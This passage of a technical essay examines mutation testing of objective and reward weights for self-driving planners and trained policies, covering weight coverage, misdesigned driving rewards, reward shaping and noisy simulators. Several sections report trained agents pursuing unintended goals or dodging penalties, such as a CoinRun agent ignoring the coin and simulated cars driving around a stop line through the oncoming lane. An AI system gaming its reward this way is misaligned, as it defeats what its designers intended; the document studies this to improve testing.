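If P never stops, the penalty for going left is 0 in every scenario, and changing the weight of 2 has no effect. If P stops after 5,000 steps, then in any scenario at least that long the penalty for going left is 2, so the car goes right, whereas it would go left without the term. The weight can therefore matter exactly when P eventually stops. A method that always determined whether a weight can matter would also determine whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists.

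Most real planners are easier to analyze than this. An engineer can often see from the code that an earlier component removes every candidate that a penalty would apply to. If the scenarios have a maximum length and a finite set of starting conditions, a tester could in principle try them all, but ten conditions with a thousand values each already give 10^30 scenarios.

### Penalties for rare emergencies

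Some weights should have no effect in most scenarios. Suppose a planner adds a penalty of 1,000 to any path that passes within half a metre of a person. Deleting this penalty should not change the car's path in ordinary driving. If it did, the rest of the objective would favour paths that close to people, and only the penalty would be preventing the car from taking them.

The tester should therefore report coverage separately for ordinary and emergency scenarios. Even some emergency scenarios detect only very large changes to a weight. Suppose a child steps into the road and the car can either brake hard, at a cost of 30 in comfort and delay, or swerve past the child at 40 centimetres, at a cost of 12 plus the penalty. The car brakes. By the flip condition, it would swerve only if the penalty fell below 1.8% of its original value, so of the seven multipliers in the 2019 study, only 0, which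 deletes the penalty, would kill a mutant. This will often be true of large penalties, and a tester who left out deletion would wrongly conclude that those penalties had no effect.

Now suppose the child is so close that every path passes within half a metre. The penalty adds 1,000 to every path and cancels out, so the car chooses by comfort and delay and may hardly brake. A flat penalty can therefore have no effect on the choice in the worst emergencies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists a reward function that avoids this problem, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds. Its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 4,500 for hitting someone at 2 metres per second and 100,500 at 10 metres per second, so it still favours braking when a collision is unavoidable.

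### What a kill leaves open

In ordinary mutation testing, a kill usually means that a test failed, so the suite would have caught that mistake, but in weight mutation it means only that two paths differ. Laurent and colleagues had no pass/fail rule for their planner, because a car can drive badly without crashing, or make the best possible decision and still crash. Unless a person or an automatic check evaluates the path, a suite that covers a weight could still miss a badly wrong value for it.

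The lorry example shows that a scenario can cover a weight at very different values, including wrong ones. With a comfort weight of 1, the car accelerates hard past the lorry. With a weight of 2 it waits behind the lorry, and with a weight of 6 it squeezes past. The scenario covers the comfort weight in all three versions, because some change to the weight changes the path, but at most one version drives as its designers intended.

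A kill may also reveal a harmful effect. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Bradley Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that train driving agents by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 of the reward functions include terms for how the car should drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane, rather than for what it should achieve. One of those papers, on a racing game, reports that the cars missed the best line around the track partly because the reward kept them in the centre. Mutating that term's weight would probably change the cars' path, so the tester would count the weight as covered.

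A term missing from the objective has no weight to change, so weight coverage can't reveal its absence. If a self-driving car's objective rewards progress and ignores the passengers' experience, a test suite can cover every weight even though the car accelerates and brakes violently.

### Reward functions that accept too many crashes

Knox and colleagues also developed a way to work out what a set of weights implies without training or running an agent. They compare the total reward in three cases: the car reaches its destination, drives well until it crashes halfway, or stays parked. They examined ten of the 19 papers closely, usually writing to the researchers for missing details, and could make the comparison for nine.

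People would presumably rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions give the crash a higher total. One of the seven is for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be held to real-world standards. Here are the totals for two of the seven and for one that ranks the drives correctly:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed |
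|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| A roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| A junction with a clear view | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The roundabout function subtracts 10 for a collision, but the car earns about 5 for every tenth of a second at the best speed, so the penalty cancels only about a fifth of a second of driving at that speed.

The junction function subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for each timestep, and adds 1 for getting across. Its collision penalty clearly matters. Without it, the crash would score −0.1 and beat staying parked. But ranking the three drives correctly isn't enough, because a real car faces a risk of crashing rather than a certainty. The number of completed crossings per crash at which driving and staying parked score equally is:

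```
(parked - crash) / (completed - parked)
    = (-1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 1)
    ≈ 5.1
```

Under this reward function, setting off therefore scores better than staying parked as long as the car completes more than about five crossings per crash. Multiplying the collision penalty by 10 raises that threshold to 55, which is still a terrible driving record. At either value, deleting the penalty makes a certain crash score better than staying parked, so a test that checks only whether deletion changes the preferred drive can't distinguish the two values.

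Over the short distance of a crossing, this break-even point is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The only other function that ranks the drives correctly is from LeTS-Drive, and it breaks even at 1.02 kilometres per crash. The appendix gives that function's crash total as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The correct total is about −2,342, which is consistent with the 1.02 kilometres.

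Weight mutation would probably have exposed one of these faults. CARLA's reward function gives 1 point per metre of progress and multiplies collision damage by 0.00002. If damage ranges from 0 to 1, as Knox and colleagues assume, a total wreck lowers the reward by the same amount as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Even increasing the damage weight tenfold would make almost no difference, so it would be very hard to cover. The car still has a reason to avoid crashing, because a crash ends the drive and forfeits the remaining reward.

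The totals depend on assumptions, because Knox and colleagues often had to estimate the length of a drive and counted later rewards in full, while most of the papers discount them during training. They also consider the argument that collision penalties should be low because an inexperienced agent facing a high penalty may learn never to move. They suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves. Neither the assumptions nor the argument for low penalties makes the trade-offs acceptable as a description of good driving.

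Weights can also work better in the tests than on real roads. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. If designers tune the weights on a suite and then measure coverage on the same suite, the kills show only that the weights matter in the situations used for tuning. On other roads, a term may have no effect or a much larger one.

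### Do suites that kill more mutants find more faults?

Most of the evidence comes from conventional software. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by a test that exposed the fault, to check whether that test also caught mutants. It did for 73% of the faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, and 17% had no link to mutants. A test suite's ability to kill mutants also predicted its ability to find real faults better than the share of statements it ran did.

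Just and colleagues did not control for suite size. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because it has more tests. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) compared suites of equal size, using real faults from four C programs and five Java programs, and found that the correlation between mutation score and fault detection became weak. One reason is that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the score mostly counted mutants unrelated to those faults. Even so, the suites with the highest scores found significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. Papadakis and colleagues conclude that mutants are a good guide for improving a suite, but that a small difference in score is weak evidence of which of two suites is better.

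*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) supports using mutants as a guide to writing tests. It analyses almost 15 million mutants and finds that developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests and left fewer mutants alive. Its analysis of past high-priority faults also suggests that a surviving mutant would have pointed to the missing test before the fault caused problems.

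In the newest study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for Java methods with known bugs. They ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 configurations. Configurations whose tests killed more mutants also found more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.863. Among suites from a single model, the correlation was weak. The number of tests made little difference, probably because each model wrote as many tests as a method seemed to need, while earlier researchers had drawn tests at random from a large pool.

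That pattern suggests that mutation scores are better for telling good test writers from bad ones than for ranking suites by the same writer. A company comparing two versions of its own driving suite is making the second kind of comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that mutation analysis doesn't apply when the aim is to expose a bug already in the code, because mutation analysis requires a test suite that passes on the original program. Tests based on faulty code can even pass only while the fault remains. In one case, a function wrongly treated two identical pieces of text as different because the program stored them in different formats, and the model wrote a test requiring that answer. Weight mutation doesn't need passing tests, but it has a similar weakness because it compares every mutant with the original planner, even if the original's weights are wrong.

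Another reason the evidence transfers poorly to weight coverage is that the mutants in these studies imitate programming mistakes, while weight mutants do not. A planner with six weights also allows only seven coverage scores, from zero to six weights covered, so many suites of very different quality will get the same score.

### When more coverage found no more faults

Situation coverage, a different criterion, measures how many combinations of road layout, weather, traffic and similar conditions a test suite includes. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) tested it by seeding faults in a simulated car. Generating more candidate maps raised coverage from 38% to 68%, but coverage correlated only weakly with the share of runs that found a fault.

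Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, tried again in CARLA with a car approaching a T-junction. Their systematic generator keeps count of the conditions it has used and favours the ones it has used least. An earlier experiment with the same generator had found that random generation did better, and they suspected that its faults had been too easy to find. They therefore seeded three milder ones in the part of the car that detects other vehicles:

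- The car needed a detection probability of 0.80 instead of 0.70 before it recognised a vehicle.
- It ignored vehicles outside the middle 60% of the camera image, where normally it ignored only those in the outer 4%.
- It made an emergency stop only when another vehicle was within 1.5 metres, instead of 2.5.

Random generation again exposed more failures overall. The two methods did about equally well on the fault that narrowed the camera image. With the shorter braking distance, the systematic method produced 27 failures, fewer than with no seeded fault. Proma and Alexander suggest that the car's simple algorithm and single camera may explain this drop. The drop also suggests that their counts are noisy, so the study is better evidence that systematic coverage gave no clear advantage than that random generation is superior.

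These faults were in perception, and situation coverage describes the car's surroundings rather than its decisions. Weight coverage might do better on faults in the planner. In 2019, Laurent and colleagues planned to test whether weight coverage is associated with good fault detection, but no published study seems to have done so.

The experiment would be practical to run. A tester could build a pool of 200 varied scenarios and run the original planner and its 42 mutants on all of them, which takes 8,600 simulations. Seeding 20 faults, such as swapped weights or an object missing from the planner's input, would take another 4,000. The tester could then draw thousands of ten-scenario suites from the pool without running more simulations, and check whether the suites that cover more weights also expose more faults. Keeping every suite at ten scenarios would remove the effect of suite size.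 The study would also need a rule for deciding when a faulty planner has driven unacceptably, because counting every changed path as a failure would favour the suites that are best at changing paths.

### Meeting the criterion with contrived scenarios

*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes weight coverage as a measure of whether a test suite is sufficient. Laurent and colleagues proposed it only as a minimal condition. The survey's stronger claim could encourage testers to aim for the score itself.

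Near-ties offer an easy way to raise it. Suppose a barrel stands in the middle of a wide, empty road. The car can pass on either side, and the table gives each term after weighting:

| Side | Safety | Comfort | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 20.00 |
| Right | 10.02 | 3.95 | 6.04 | 20.01 |

The car passes on the left. Deleting the safety term, halving the delay weight or multiplying the comfort weight by 1.5 makes it pass on the right. The two paths are metres apart, so under the path oracle this one scenario covers all three weights, although it hardly matters which side the car passes on. An automated search rewarded for each kill would produce many scenarios like this.

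A search can also kill a mutant by using road users who behave as no person would. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* designs a simulated pedestrian to create difficult tests and gives it its own weighted objective. One term draws the pedestrian towards the car. Two others penalise time on the road and changes of direction, to discourage extremely unrealistic movements. A search for weight coverage could include similar penalties, but someone would also have to choose weights for them.

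The tester can detect a contrived near-tie by moving the barrel ten centimetres and repeating the test. If the kill disappears, it depended on an exact arrangement that the car may never meet. The tester can also record how far the term separates the two candidates. In the barrel scenario, safety separates them by only 0.02 out of 10, while the penalty for passing close to a person separated braking from swerving by 1,000.

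It is safer to build the suite from known hazards and traffic records first, then measure weight coverage and use the surviving mutants to look for gaps. Someone should still watch each scenario the search adds and be able to explain why a car might encounter it.

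## Does the test work on a policy that was trained on the objective?

Every planner discussed so far computes its objective each time it chooses a path, so a new weight takes effect at the next decision. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program uses the objective, called the reward, to score the agent's actions during training, and adjusts a neural network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After training, the network receives a description of the situation and returns an action without computing the reward or having access to it.

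If a tester changes the collision penalty in the reward from 10 to 0 after training, the network still returns the same actions. Every mutant of every weight therefore survives every scenario, and the mutation score is zero. The score would be zero for any suite and any reward, even one in which every term had strongly shaped the policy, so it gives no information about either the suite or the reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* describes reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", rather than a goal that the agent consults.

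The test is informative only if the tester changes the weight somewhere it still affects behaviour. This can be in training, in an input to the policy, or in a calculation the agent makes when it acts.

### Retraining with the new weight

The direct approach is to change the weight, train a new policy from scratch and compare it with the original on the evaluation suite. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) retrained agents in this way with 11 mutation operators, one of which adds random noise to the reward. Each test case is a whole environment. For example, when the agent's task is to balance a pole on a cart, the test cases vary the masses of the pole and the cart.

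Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) based the mutation operators in *muPRL* on faults that developers had discussed in 2,787 forum posts, bug reports and code changes. They note that the weights of a reward's components are hard to set by hand and can greatly affect what the agent learns. A mutant that changes these weights may therefore resemble a real mistake, which is what Shin wanted from mutation operators.

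Retraining a policy for each mutant is slow. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and each policy took 8 to 10 days on one high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training one policy on the original objective and one on each of 42 mutants would take about a year, and longer if the tester repeated runs to allow for chance differences between them.

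Some of the earlier shortcuts also stop working. Doubling every weight leaves the best policy unchanged, but Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that rescaling the reward has a large effect on the outcome of training. A tenfold increase is also not guaranteed to change the behaviour wherever a smaller increase did.

The tester also has to choose the oracle carefully, because researchers often compare agents by their total reward. Suppose a walking robot earns 10 for following commands and loses 4 for jerky movements. Deleting the penalty raises its total from 6 to 10 even if it walks as before. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), in which an AI agent tuned the reward of a four-legged robot, warns that comparing totals across different weights can mislead. The tester should compare the robots' movements, or score both policies with the original weights.

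### Policies that take the weights as an input

Some developers train a single policy for many weightings. They draw new weights for each training episode, use them to score the agent and give them to the network as input. A tester can change a weight after training by changing that input. *AMOR* (2025) uses this method to adjust how a simulated character moves and to transfer difficult movements to a physical robot. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses it with a reward that adds up terms for safety, rule-keeping, progress and comfort, so even an end-to-end driving system can have weights to mutate.

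Sisask and colleagues' policies also take most of their reward weights as inputs. During training, the weight on hitting the edge of the road varied between 0 and 1. Cars with a low weight left the road more often, but above 0.25 the weight made no difference. If a tester started from a weight of 1, halving it would probably not change how often the car left the road, but deleting it would.

The range of weights used in training limits which mutants make sense. Sisask and colleagues set nearly all the weights to their highest training values when they evaluated the policies. Multiplying one of those weights by 10 would give the network an input far outside its training range, and the result might show only how the network reacts to unfamiliar inputs. The collision weight also controls whether a collision ends a car's episode, which happens only if the weight is at least 0.5. Lowering it from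 1 to 0.4 therefore changes both how much collisions count in the objective and whether they end the episode.

The tester should also change the weight only for the car under test, even though the same network drives all the cars. Pairs in which both cars had a collision weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions, so giving every car the mutated weight would exaggerate the mutation's effect.

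A network may also fail to learn what its weight inputs mean. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They trained agents on three games, ran each agent with 30 evenly spaced weightings, and calculated the rank correlation between each weight and the agent's score on that term. A correlation of 1 means a higher weight always went with a higher score, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

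| Game | Correlations for its three terms |
|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.874, 0.733, 0.695 |
| Battle arena | 0.737, 0.520, 0.056 |
| Snake | 0.959, −0.160, −0.655 |

The correlation of 0.056 is for a term about towers. If a mutant of that weight survived, it might be because the network had never learned to use the input, which is another possible explanation for an uncovered weight. The correlation of −0.655 is stranger, because more weight went with a lower score. By the earlier result on direction, exactly optimal policies would not do this, so their correlation over an even spread of weightings shouldn't be clearly negative.

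Standard measures can hide such problems. In the battle arena, an agent that took no weights as input scored higher than the weight-conditioned agent on hypervolume, a common measure of how good a set of compromises is.

Taking weights as inputs can also make a policy worse. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a driving policy that received its goal, collision and off-road weights had a goal score of 94.70%, while two policies that received other signals scored about 98.3%. A developer might therefore deploy a policy without weight inputs, and a tester who trained a second version with them would be testing a different policy from the deployed one. An input can also cover several terms at once. The robot in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives one weight for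 all its movement terms and one for all the terms that protect its load, so a tester can't change the weight of one term alone.

### Agents that still add up scores when they act

Some learned systems are closer to the 2019 planner. In the driving system that *Hydra-MDP* (2024) describes, a neural network predicts several scores for each candidate path. The system combines them into a cost and takes the path with the lowest:

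```
cost = -( w1 * log(similarity to human driving)
        + w2 * log(no collision)
        + w3 * log(staying on the road)
        + w4 * log(5 * time_to_collision + 2 * comfort + 5 * progress) )
```

Changing w1, w2, w3 or w4 doesn't affect the predicted scores, so the cost is an ordinary weighted sum and the flip condition applies. Changing the numbers inside the last logarithm may have only a limited effect. Suppose one path has a comfort score of 0.9 and another 0.6. The first path's advantage in the last line only approaches w4 × log(1.5), or about 0.41 × w4, however far the tester raises the 2 that multiplies comfort. If the first path is further behind than this on the other three lines, no increase in the comfort weight will make the system choose it, whereas a large enough increase always would with a plain sum.

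A kill in such a system shows that a predicted score affects the choice, but the prediction may be wrong. Hydra-MDP uses w1 to w4 partly to compensate for the network's imperfect score predictions.

*HAD* (2026) averages the candidate paths instead of picking one, giving higher-scoring paths more influence, so almost any change to a coefficient moves the planned path slightly. Suppose two candidates are a metre apart and one term puts the first ahead by 2 points. The first gets 88% of the influence. Raising the term's coefficient by 10% increases that to 90% and moves the planned path by about 2 centimetres. An oracle with a threshold of zero would count this as a kill, so nearly every scenario would cover nearly every weight.

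Developers can also add a weighted preference to an already trained and frozen policy. In *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026), a robot stopped following the preference when the preference's weight was very large. It succeeded as often as the unsteered policy only because of this, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The flip condition for whole policies

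The earlier mathematics also applies to an ideal learner, one whose training always finds the policy with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the objective is a weighted sum of costs over a whole drive. Because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, a policy's expected cost is the weighted sum of its expected totals for each term.

The flip condition requires only a weighted sum, so it works with these expected totals in place of one path's values. G becomes the difference in expected cost between two policies, and D becomes the difference in their expected totals for one term. Here is an example with weights of 20 on near misses, 1 on harsh braking and 2 on delay:

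| Policy | Near misses per drive | Harsh braking | Minutes of delay | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 2 + 2 + 10 = 14 |
| Brisk | 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | 6 + 4 + 5 = 15 |

G is 1, and wD for near misses is 20 × 0.2 = 4. The brisk policy is better when K is below 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. At K = 0.7 the weight is 14, and the expected costs are 13.4 for the cautious policy and 13.2 for the brisk one.

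With 12 possible actions in each of 1,000 situations, there are 12^1000 policies, too many for a tester to list. But a policy is optimal if no change to its action in a single situation would improve it, so the tester needs only 11,000 comparisons, one for each of the 11 alternative actions in each situation. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) uses linear inequalities to mark how far a reward can change before a policy stops being optimal.

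Real training falls short of producing an exactly optimal policy, especially for rare events. Such a policy takes the best action in every situation it can meet, however unlikely, but a network learns mostly from what happens often. If a child runs into the road in one training drive out of 100,000, the penalty for hitting the child may have no visible effect on the policy, even though the flip condition predicts an effect.

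### Terms that only help the agent learn

Developers often add a term to guide an agent towards behaviour that it would take a long time to discover by chance. This is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced potential shaping, the kind described earlier. The developer assigns a number Φ, the *potential*, to every situation. When the agent moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives an extra reward:

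```
F(s, s') = γ * Φ(s') - Φ(s)
```

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The theorem is that adding F to the original reward does not change which policies are optimal. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also says that any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the task.

Klassen's slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example with a bicycle on a row of four squares. Each move between squares has a reward of −1, and moving from the last square to the goal has a reward of 100. There is no discounting (γ = 1). Suppose a developer adds 3 for each move between squares in the right direction. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.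 Alternatively, the developer can give the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. This still adds 3 for a forward move between squares, but it also subtracts 3 for a backward move.

| Route from the first square | Original reward | 3 per forward move | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
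| Forward and back ten times, then to the goal | 77 | 116 | 86 |

The potential adds 9 to every route, so the direct route is still the best. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

In theory, then, every mutant of a potential-shaping weight is equivalent to the original, but retraining without the term may produce a quite different policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some learning methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates of how good each action is. An agent that starts with worse estimates may still be far from the best policy when training ends. A tester who finds a difference can train both policies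 for longer. If the difference shrinks, the term probably only helped the agent learn.

A coding error can give such a term a lasting effect. Thomas and colleagues list a potential that isn't zero at the end of an episode as a real fault. If episodes can end in several places with different potentials, the agent keeps more credit at some endings than others, which can change which ending is best. Many guidance terms never had the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful reinforcement learning in robotics uses simpler shaping terms that can change the best policy.

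### Policies that learned a different goal

A policy can also learn to pursue something that accompanied the reward during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent remained capable but pursued the wrong goal. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.

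Retraining would give a misleading result for CoinRun. With the coin's reward set to 0, nothing would teach the agent to go right, so the new policy would differ from the original in nearly every level. The tester would count the coin's weight as covered, although the original policy ignores the coin. Killing this mutant would show only that the reward influenced training. To find out what the policy learned from the reward, the tester has to move the coin and run the frozen policy, which requires no retraining.

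Sisask and colleagues ran a similar check on stop lines, which had no term in their reward. Hiding the stop line from the policy changed which car gave way in only one of 63 scenarios where two cars approached a junction or roundabout.

More varied training helped in these games. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere in the level.

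*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training maximises the average reward, but not when it minimises the worst expected regret, where regret is how far the agent's result falls short of the best possible one. Minimising the worst case stops the agent from neglecting rare levels in which the coin is elsewhere, as it can when only the average matters. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that the theory calls for.

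In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, often one shape first and then another. They found that agents kept some of their preference for the first goal after training on the second. Similarly, if a tester saves time by training the original policy a little further with the changed weight, the resulting mutant might keep habits from the original reward and survive where a policy trained from scratch would not.

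Training can also teach an agent to avoid a penalty in an unintended way. Sisask and colleagues penalize a car for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spans only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 violations they inspected, the car drove around the line through the oncoming lane. Without the penalty, the car would probably drive straight over the line, so the tester would count the penalty's weight as covered.

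### Rewards learned from people

Developers may also learn a reward from human choices instead of writing it by hand. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even if the data is unlimited. In the lorry example, suppose someone watches a driver stay behind the lorry on path A and tries to infer the comfort weight. Both 2 and 4 explain the choice, but their mutants behave differently:

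| Inferred comfort weight | Choice | After halving the weight | After multiplying it by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | A |
| 4 | A | A | B |

The paper points out that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Here it is harmless for choosing a path but not for mutation testing. Watching the driver in more situations would narrow the range of possible weights.

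A learned reward is often a neural network that returns a single number. It may have millions of parameters, but none is the weight on comfort, so the tester has nothing to multiply by 0 or 10. Reward models for language models can have the same problem. Developers can avoid it by learning a separate score for each part of the objective. *MAPL* (2026) does this for a walking robot, learning scores for velocity, stability and smoothness from rankings of 2,000 pairs of movements. Retraining with different combinations of scores showed that velocity alone produced almost no useful walking, while all three together earned nearly twice the return of the best combination of two.

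### Removing one reward term at a time

Researchers in robotics already retrain policies without individual reward terms to see which ones matter. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, did this for 11 terms in the reward of a four-legged robot that climbs and jumps over obstacles. They measured how often each new policy completed a simulated obstacle course and how much torque its joints used, as a rough measure of wasted effort. Here are seven of the removals:

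| Term removed | Course completed | Average squared torque |
|---|---|---|
| None (expected range) | 87.26% or more | 14,526 to 15,990 |
| Abrupt changes of action | 0.20% | 16,136 |
| Torque | 1.17% | 31,588 |
| Collisions | 44.92% | 17,535 |
| Trotting | 65.82% | 14,300 |
| Joint acceleration | 91.99% | 16,677 |
| Stumbling | 92.77% | 16,148 |
| Variation in torque | 89.45% | 14,996 |

Removing any of eight terms pushed completion below the expected range. Of the other three terms, joint acceleration and stumbling still affected the torque when removed. Only removing the penalty on variation in torque had no clear effect on any measure. According to the paper's text, removing that penalty changed the torque significantly, but the reported figure is inside the expected range. The range comes from only four policies, so a result just outside it, such as the 83.59% for one of the other removals,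 is weak evidence that the removed term matters.

Gagné-Labelle and colleagues suggest that the penalty on torque variation had no effect because its coefficient is a million times smaller than the one on abrupt changes of action. The two penalties measure different quantities, so comparing their coefficients isn't enough to show whether this explanation is right. Every mutant in the study deletes a term, so none tests a larger coefficient. Retraining with ten or a thousand times the coefficient would show whether the penalty could have an effect.

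The completion rate also combines all the obstacles on the course. Without the collision penalty, the robot failed more than half the time, but the rate doesn't show whether it failed at the weaving poles, the ramp or the jump. A separate record for each obstacle would show which ones a suite needs to cover the collision weight. It could also show effects that cancel out, such as when removing a term makes the robot worse on stairs but better at crossing gaps.

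In *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025), a robot trained without a term for regular steps consistently fell when it had to follow a rhombus-shaped path, so that scenario covers the term. Recording several measures also helps. When *RuN* (2025) removed the task reward from a humanoid robot's training, the robot imitated its reference movements better but failed at its task.

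Most of the time in such a study goes to training. Each policy in *Acrobotics* takes about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card, so training the 11 deletion mutants would take less than two days, and training a tenfold mutant for each term would take about two more. Testing every policy on each obstacle separately would add only simulation time, so simulated walking robots are a practical place to try weight coverage on trained policies.

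## How can behaviour that varies from run to run be compared?

The 2019 planner and its simulator gave the same path every time, so any difference between a mutant and the original came from the changed weight. Most agents vary from run to run. If an agent's path differs slightly on every run, an oracle with a threshold of zero kills every mutant in every scenario, and it would also kill an exact copy of the agent.

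Simulators cause some of this variation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes driving tests that pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator. One possible cause is the timing of messages between the simulator and the driving system. If a steering command arrives one frame late, the car starts turning slightly later.

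A trained policy may also give each action a probability and choose at random according to those probabilities. Retraining adds more variation, because it usually starts from random network parameters and random early experiences. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents with the DQN algorithm to balance a pole on a cart. The agents differed only in their seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Their rewards averaged 414, with a standard deviation of 143. All 20 agents trained with another algorithm, PPO, scored 500.

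Small differences can also grow during a run. Suppose an unchanged car reaches a roundabout a tenth of a second later on its second run than on its first. On the first run it enters ahead of a lorry, and on the second it has to wait. Ten seconds later, its positions in the two runs are 60 metres apart. Raising the path oracle's threshold above 60 metres would prevent this false kill, but the oracle would then miss almost every real effect.

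### Comparing distributions instead of paths

In the barrel scenario, passing on the left cost 20.00 and passing on the right cost 20.01. Suppose noise in the simulator makes the unchanged car pass on the left in 60% of runs and on the right in 40%. Two runs of the same car then take different sides 48% of the time. Averaging the paths doesn't help, because combining paths that pass 2 metres to the left and 2 metres to the right gives a path close to the barrel.

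The tester can instead compare how often each version of the car does something. If a mutant passes on the left in 95% of runs, the weight has affected the choice, even though both versions sometimes take each side. The definition of weight coverage becomes:

```
Scenario s covers weight w_i under metric M if
there is some other value w_i' such that
    the distribution of M over runs with w_i
differs from
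    the distribution of M over runs with w_i'
while every other weight keeps its original value.
```

Taken literally, this definition is too easy to satisfy. In a noisy planner, a slightly higher comfort weight might raise the share of left passes from 60% to 60.1%, and the scenario would then count as covering the weight. The tester therefore has to decide how large a difference matters.

The tester also has to decide which feature of the distributions to compare. If the original always passes a van at 2 metres and a mutant passes at 1 metre in half its runs and 3 metres in the other half, their average distances are equal. Comparing averages would not reveal the mutant's close passes, but counting passes within 1.5 metres would.

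If the tester controls the random numbers, running the original and the mutant with the same seeds can remove some of the noise. Both then face the same pedestrians and gusts of wind until they first make different decisions. After that, the same random number may be used for something different in each run. Shared seeds also can't remove noise from message timing.

### Parameter coverage on a noisy simulator

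In their 2023 study of parameter coverage, Laurent and colleagues accounted for this variation by statistically comparing repeated runs of the driving system Autonomoose. They found that parameter coverage distinguishes between scenarios, although noise could have made every scenario appear to cover every parameter, or too strict a statistical test could have left no coverage to detect.

A grant report in KAKEN, a Japanese database of research projects, describes noise in simulators such as Autonomoose as a major issue for generating scenarios. Slight noise can seriously mislead a search because the search keeps whichever results look best. Suppose a simulated car's true closest distance to another vehicle is 2 metres in each of 100 scenarios, and the measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. The lowest measurement will typically be about 1.25 metres. A search for dangerous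 scenarios would choose that scenario, although it is no more dangerous than the rest.

Running every scenario many times would solve this but takes a lot of computation. Arcaini and colleagues instead average each result with those of the most similar scenarios the search has already run, weighting some neighbours more than others. If a scenario measured 1.2 metres and its three nearest neighbours measured 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, a plain average would be 1.8. They report that the weighted average gives a more representative value for the same amount of computation.

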